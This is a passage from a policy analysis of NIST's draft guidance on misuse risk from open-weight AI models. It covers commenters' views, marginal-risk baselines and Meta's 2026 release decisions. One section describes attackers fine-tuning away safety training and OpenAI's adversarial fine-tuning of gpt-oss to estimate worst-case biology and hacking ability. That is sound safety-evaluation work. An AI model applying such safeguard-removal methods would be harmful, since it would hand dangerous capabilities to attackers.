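Several other commenters also thought the first draft was poorly suited to open models. In *Comment on NIST/AISI AI 800-1*, Ball (2024), then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, reviewed the 14 example safeguards in the draft's Appendix B. Ball counted nine that were incompatible with open models and a tenth that seemed to advise against releasing weights at all. The remaining four were steps that any developer can take before release.

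In *Comments of TechFreedom*, a think tank's submission, Jung (2024) called Practices 5.1 to 5.3 "flatly hostile to open-source models" and asked NIST to write separate guidance for open and closed models. Jung overstated the case by claiming that the institute mentioned weighing benefits only in a note on the last page, since Practice 2.1 also had developers weigh benefits when they set their limits.

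Mozilla objected that the institute assumed a single organisation controls each model, whereas in open-source projects many parties handle a model. It suggested that NIST describe different levels of openness, from a chat interface to downloadable weights, and list the risks of each. The Center for AI Policy, which wanted stricter guidance, later also asked for examples of release at different levels of openness.

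University researchers viewed the guidance more favourably. A group writing for Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, supported it overall but wanted the AI Safety Institute to state that advice such as API monitoring should not discourage open release "absent evidence of marginal risk". Princeton CITP (2024), a technology policy centre, also wanted release decisions to depend on marginal risk. It urged developers to help protect likely targets of attacks, for example by giving the makers of critical software early access to a model so they can find and fix flaws.

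### The case for stricter guidance

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argued for caution because models' abilities are hard to measure. MIRI (2024) pointed out that easy or badly designed tests can miss some of a model's abilities. A model that fails to exploit one kind of software flaw may still exploit another, especially if an attacker gives it the right documentation. "We should not assume that uncertainty makes things safer," MIRI wrote. For powerful models, it advised developers to choose a form of release they can reverse and to "prioritize deployment via API rather than releasing model weights".

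The AI Alliance had also started from the immaturity of the science, but it concluded that NIST should not expect developers to use methods that did not yet exist. MIRI concluded nearly the opposite, that developers who lack those methods should avoid decisions they cannot undo. MIRI has the better argument about any single irreversible release, because a developer that underestimates a closed model can still withdraw it. But MIRI also expected the uncertainty to last, perhaps for the foreseeable future, so its advice could keep the most capable models closed indefinitely, and it did not estimate what would be lost as a result.

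MIRI also wanted independent experts to review, and ideally set or approve, the limits on acceptable risk. Its example was a chance of no more than 1 in 1,000 that releasing a model leads to over 1,000 deaths. It admitted that nobody has a good way to tell whether a developer has exceeded such a limit. For the worst risks, it therefore asked for a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the release is safe, which would be independently assessed.

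Schuett, Williams, Buhl and colleagues (2024) at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford took a more moderate position. They said open models significantly benefit research, outside oversight and the spread of control, but acknowledged that publishing weights carries risks, including that nobody can deny particular people, such as terrorists, access to an open model. They wanted developers to assess highly capable models more extensively before publishing the weights, and not to publish a model "more capable than all existing models". Developers of less capable models could follow a lighter version of the guidance.

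Schuett and colleagues also argued that risk estimates were too unreliable to base release decisions on. They preferred limits based on abilities, under which a developer would release a model only if it lacked a dangerous ability or had adequate safeguards for it. In the second draft, the institute replaced its limits for each threat with a similar pairing of abilities and safeguards. People who wanted stricter guidance had asked for a change that could look like a concession to industry, though it is unclear whether their letter prompted the change.

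The Center for AI Policy still wanted stronger guidance after the second draft. It asked that companies decide how much risk is unacceptable before they measure it, which would make it harder to adjust the limit to fit the result. It also wanted companies to promise not to retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns in good faith, and to report security incidents as well as confirmed misuse.

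### What to compare a new model with

Most commenters accepted marginal risk as the measure but did not settle on a baseline. Princeton CITP measured the risk a release adds to that of "already-released models as well as existing technology". It advised developers to update their assessments as others openly release more capable models, which would make each release part of the baseline for the next.

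Suppose attackers break into 20 hospitals per year before anyone publishes a capable model, and every developer is willing to publish a model that adds no more than five break-ins. Five developers publish in turn, and each model adds four.

| Release | Break-ins a year | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 28 | 4 | 8 |
| Third | 32 | 4 | 12 |
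| Fourth | 36 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 40 | 4 | 20 |

All five developers stayed within their limit, yet the number of break-ins doubled. If they had all measured from the original 20 break-ins, only the first release would have passed. The result would be the same if one company had published all five models.

Defenders of the moving baseline can reply that a developer controls only its own release. When the fifth developer decides, attackers can already break into 36 hospitals a year. Withholding the model would prevent four more break-ins, not 20, and would also deny everyone its benefits. Hospitals may also use the same models to find their own weaknesses, so the total number of break-ins could fall even if each release helps attackers somewhat.

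This is a good reply for a developer making one decision, but it works less well as a rule for the whole industry. Each release makes the next one easier to justify, and no developer counts that effect among its own four break-ins. Someone also has to track total risk, because it can keep rising while a developer follows the second draft, which covers only marginal risk.

The rule that Schuett and colleagues proposed also has a moving baseline. If "all existing models" includes closed ones, a closed developer that releases a more capable model raises the capability level at which others may publish weights.

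Meta itself now uses a partly fixed baseline. In February 2025 it published its policy for managing catastrophic risks, the Frontier AI Framework. Under the second version, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, an outcome counts only if attackers could not bring it about with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI", so earlier open models cannot disqualify an outcome. This is stricter than the comparison Meta had recommended to NTIA, which included closed models.

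Later in its process, Meta again compares its model with others, evaluating a "reference class" of similar models alongside it. One test for Meta's highest risk level is whether releasing the model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Meta could argue that it would not if a rival has already published an equally capable model. The framework also excludes harm that builds gradually, which Meta handles through other processes, so the slow rise in hospital break-ins would probably not count.

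Researchers could measure both kinds of risk by giving the same tasks to three groups: one without general-purpose AI, one with the best earlier open model, and one with the new model. The difference between the last two groups is the new model's marginal contribution, and the difference between the first and last is the total. Records of real attacks would show whether the total matters in practice. Ball wrote in September 2024 that every major security incident could have happened without open models. That was reasonable evidence about the models of the time, but it is weak evidence about much more capable ones.

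### Whether safeguards survive modification

In 2024 both sides doubted that ordinary safety training would still work once users could change a model's weights. Schuett and colleagues cited three studies from 2023 as evidence that users can remove safety measures. Ball, who favoured open release, asked NIST for guidance on emerging methods that make safeguards harder to undo. The institute had already listed such training in Appendix B.

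A developer can avoid relying on these methods by assuming that its safeguards will fail. OpenAI did this in August 2025 for gpt-oss, an open-weight model. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that its researchers acted as attackers and fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They trained it with web access for biology and on practice challenges for hacking, then compared it with other open and closed models on tests of dangerous abilities. The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" level for biological risk.

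This result is more useful than a high refusal rate because it estimates what a capable attacker could get from the weights. OpenAI showed that losing the safeguards might not matter very much for this model, but not that the safeguards would withstand an attack. A more capable model could fail the same test, and its developer would then need safeguards that attackers can't easily remove.

The test can also underestimate the danger. Stanford HAI wanted developers to treat test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since people often find ways to get more out of a model after its release. One study it cited found that changing just the format of a prompt could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Attackers with a copy of the weights can keep trying new methods for years.

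Thinking Machines Lab, another developer of open-weight models, is looking for a way to leave dangerous abilities out of them. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) accepts that release is irreversible and describes research into separating those abilities from general intelligence. If this worked, an attacker would gain much less by removing a model's refusals. The attacker might still teach the model the missing abilities, as the institute warned in the second draft when it discussed stolen weights, but that should take more skill and effort.

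Meta relied at least partly on extra safety training when it released Muse Spark Open in October 2026. It wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had added this training because open weights "carry their own considerations", and that the results showed strong safeguards. It also encouraged developers to customise the model. On the same day, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced tools for fine-tuning it and for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. These tools have many legitimate uses, but tests of the model as Meta released it cannot establish how safe it is after developers modify it.

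How much this matters depends on what the model could do before Meta added the safeguards. Meta can release a model without special safeguards under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework if the model could not contribute substantially to any catastrophic attack. A riskier model needs safeguards that bring it down to that level. Meta wrote that Muse Spark Open "met the thresholds our framework requires for release", which could be true in either case. If the model needed no special safeguards, an attacker who strips out the safety training gains little help with a catastrophic attack, but if it did need them, the decision to publish depends on training that the attacker may be able to undo.

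Independent testers could reduce this uncertainty if they received the weights before release and had as much time and computing power as a serious attacker. They would report how much work it took to remove the safeguards and what the altered model could do, and would repeat the tests as new methods appeared. Other researchers would need enough detail to check the results. Such detail was rare when the first draft came out. Stanford HAI cited a May 2024 index in which only three of 14 major developers ran tests for intentional harm that outsiders could reproduce.

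### How much a developer can leave to others

Meta had asked NTIA for a clear division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users, and many commenters agreed. Mozilla asked NIST to specify which practices apply to whom. SIIA (2024), the software trade association, wanted guidance for the whole supply chain. The Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the second draft's advice for other companies and suggested that platforms such as Hugging Face set standards for documenting how developers manage misuse. It also warned that monitoring should not involve reading users' conversations indiscriminately.

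Schuett and colleagues agreed that other companies had a part to play but thought the guidance should stay focused on developers. They wanted developers to:

- consider restricting how other companies may adapt a model
- set up two-way channels for sharing information about misuse
- include misuse of products built on the model in their plans for responding to incidents
- consider choosing cloud companies that check who is behind large training runs

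An open-weight developer can do most of this, but it can restrict adaptation only through its licence.

Hosts can limit some misuse of Muse Spark Open, but not all of it. On the day of release, Meta listed seven companies that offered the model through an API, including Groq and Together AI, and four platforms for downloading it, including Hugging Face and Google Cloud. The API companies can monitor use, and the download platforms can remove harmful copies. But people can also run the model on their own computers, without a host. Although it has 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest Llama 3.1, Meta advertised that it runs on two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them.

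Many users of the largest open models used to rely on cloud companies because of the models' size, but size is now less of an obstacle to running them privately. Hosts' efforts to prevent misuse are still valuable, because many attackers will choose whatever is cheapest and easiest. But as private use becomes easier, prevention depends more on the developer's decision before release and on outside defences, such as screening DNA orders.

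Better records of misuse would help settle how to divide the work. Stanford HAI asked for a system for reporting harmful events, and Omaar (2024) asked for a similar one in *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. If reports recorded whether the attacker used a hosted model or a private copy, and whether anyone had modified the model, officials could see which safeguards could have worked. A low count for private copies would be weak evidence of safety, though, because investigators may never learn that an attacker used one.

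### Meta's thresholds and releases

Meta's own policy gives the initial developer a large share of the responsibility. Under the first version of the Frontier AI Framework, Meta would stop work on a system that posed a critical risk and would not release it, according to Sohail, in *Meta Frontier AI Framework mentions the development of highly risky AI models*. The second version has three levels, which Meta assigns before it adds safeguards:

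| Level | What the model could do | What Meta commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Contribute substantially to a catastrophic attack during development, or uniquely enable one after release in a way Meta cannot prevent | Continue development or release only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate |
| High | Contribute substantially to a catastrophic attack after release | Release only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate |
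| Moderate or lower | Not contribute substantially to any such attack | Release, with other safeguards as needed |

The change at the critical level makes the policy more flexible, since Meta now describes conditions for continuing. But the Advanced AI Scaling Framework also reflects MIRI's concern about uncertainty, because a model can reach the critical level by introducing new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity Meta cannot estimate.

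Meta and MIRI disagree over who should decide whether to release a model. Meta's framework leaves the decision to two Meta executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. According to *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026), Meta announced an independent board in August 2026 as part of its governance of model releases. The board would meet part of MIRI's demand if it could block a release, but not if it could only give advice.

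Meta was still publishing the weights of its main models in April 2025, when it released the first Llama 4 models, but a year later it was more selective about which weights it published.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at first |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Open |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, the published version of Muse Spark 1.2 | Open |

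Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described the closed release of Muse Spark as a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy. Two days earlier, the news site Axios had reported in *Scoop* (2026), citing sources, that Meta planned to offer open versions of its new models later. It first wanted to keep some parts proprietary and make sure that the open versions did not add "new levels of safety risk". Meta therefore had both safety and commercial reasons for waiting.

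Zuckerberg argued for open models again in an August essay. He wrote that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that the United States needed open models to compete with China's, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). The same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model for laptops, and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2.

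Meta did so ten weeks after launching that model closed. Whatever Meta's motives, this is close to the staged release that the institute recommended in the second draft, and it gave Meta time to observe the model in use before anyone could download it. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta acknowledged Muse Spark Open was less capable than Muse Wonder, released three days earlier. Meta must have kept Muse Wonder closed, since it called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model.

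These choices fit what Meta told NTIA in 2024, that developers should decide case by case. They fit less well with its claim that open models are often the safer choice. If outside scrutiny made a model safer overall, Meta's most capable model would benefit most. Meta may have kept Muse Wonder closed for commercial reasons, so the decision doesn't prove that the company has changed its mind about safety.

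The timing of Meta's evidence is harder to defend. Meta published detailed test results alongside the weights of Muse Spark Open but wrote that the full evaluation report would be "available soon". It had promised in its framework to publish such reports "in a timely manner" and to update them promptly when a closed model becomes open. By the time outsiders can read the full report and point out a serious mistake, people may already have downloaded copies that Meta cannot recall.
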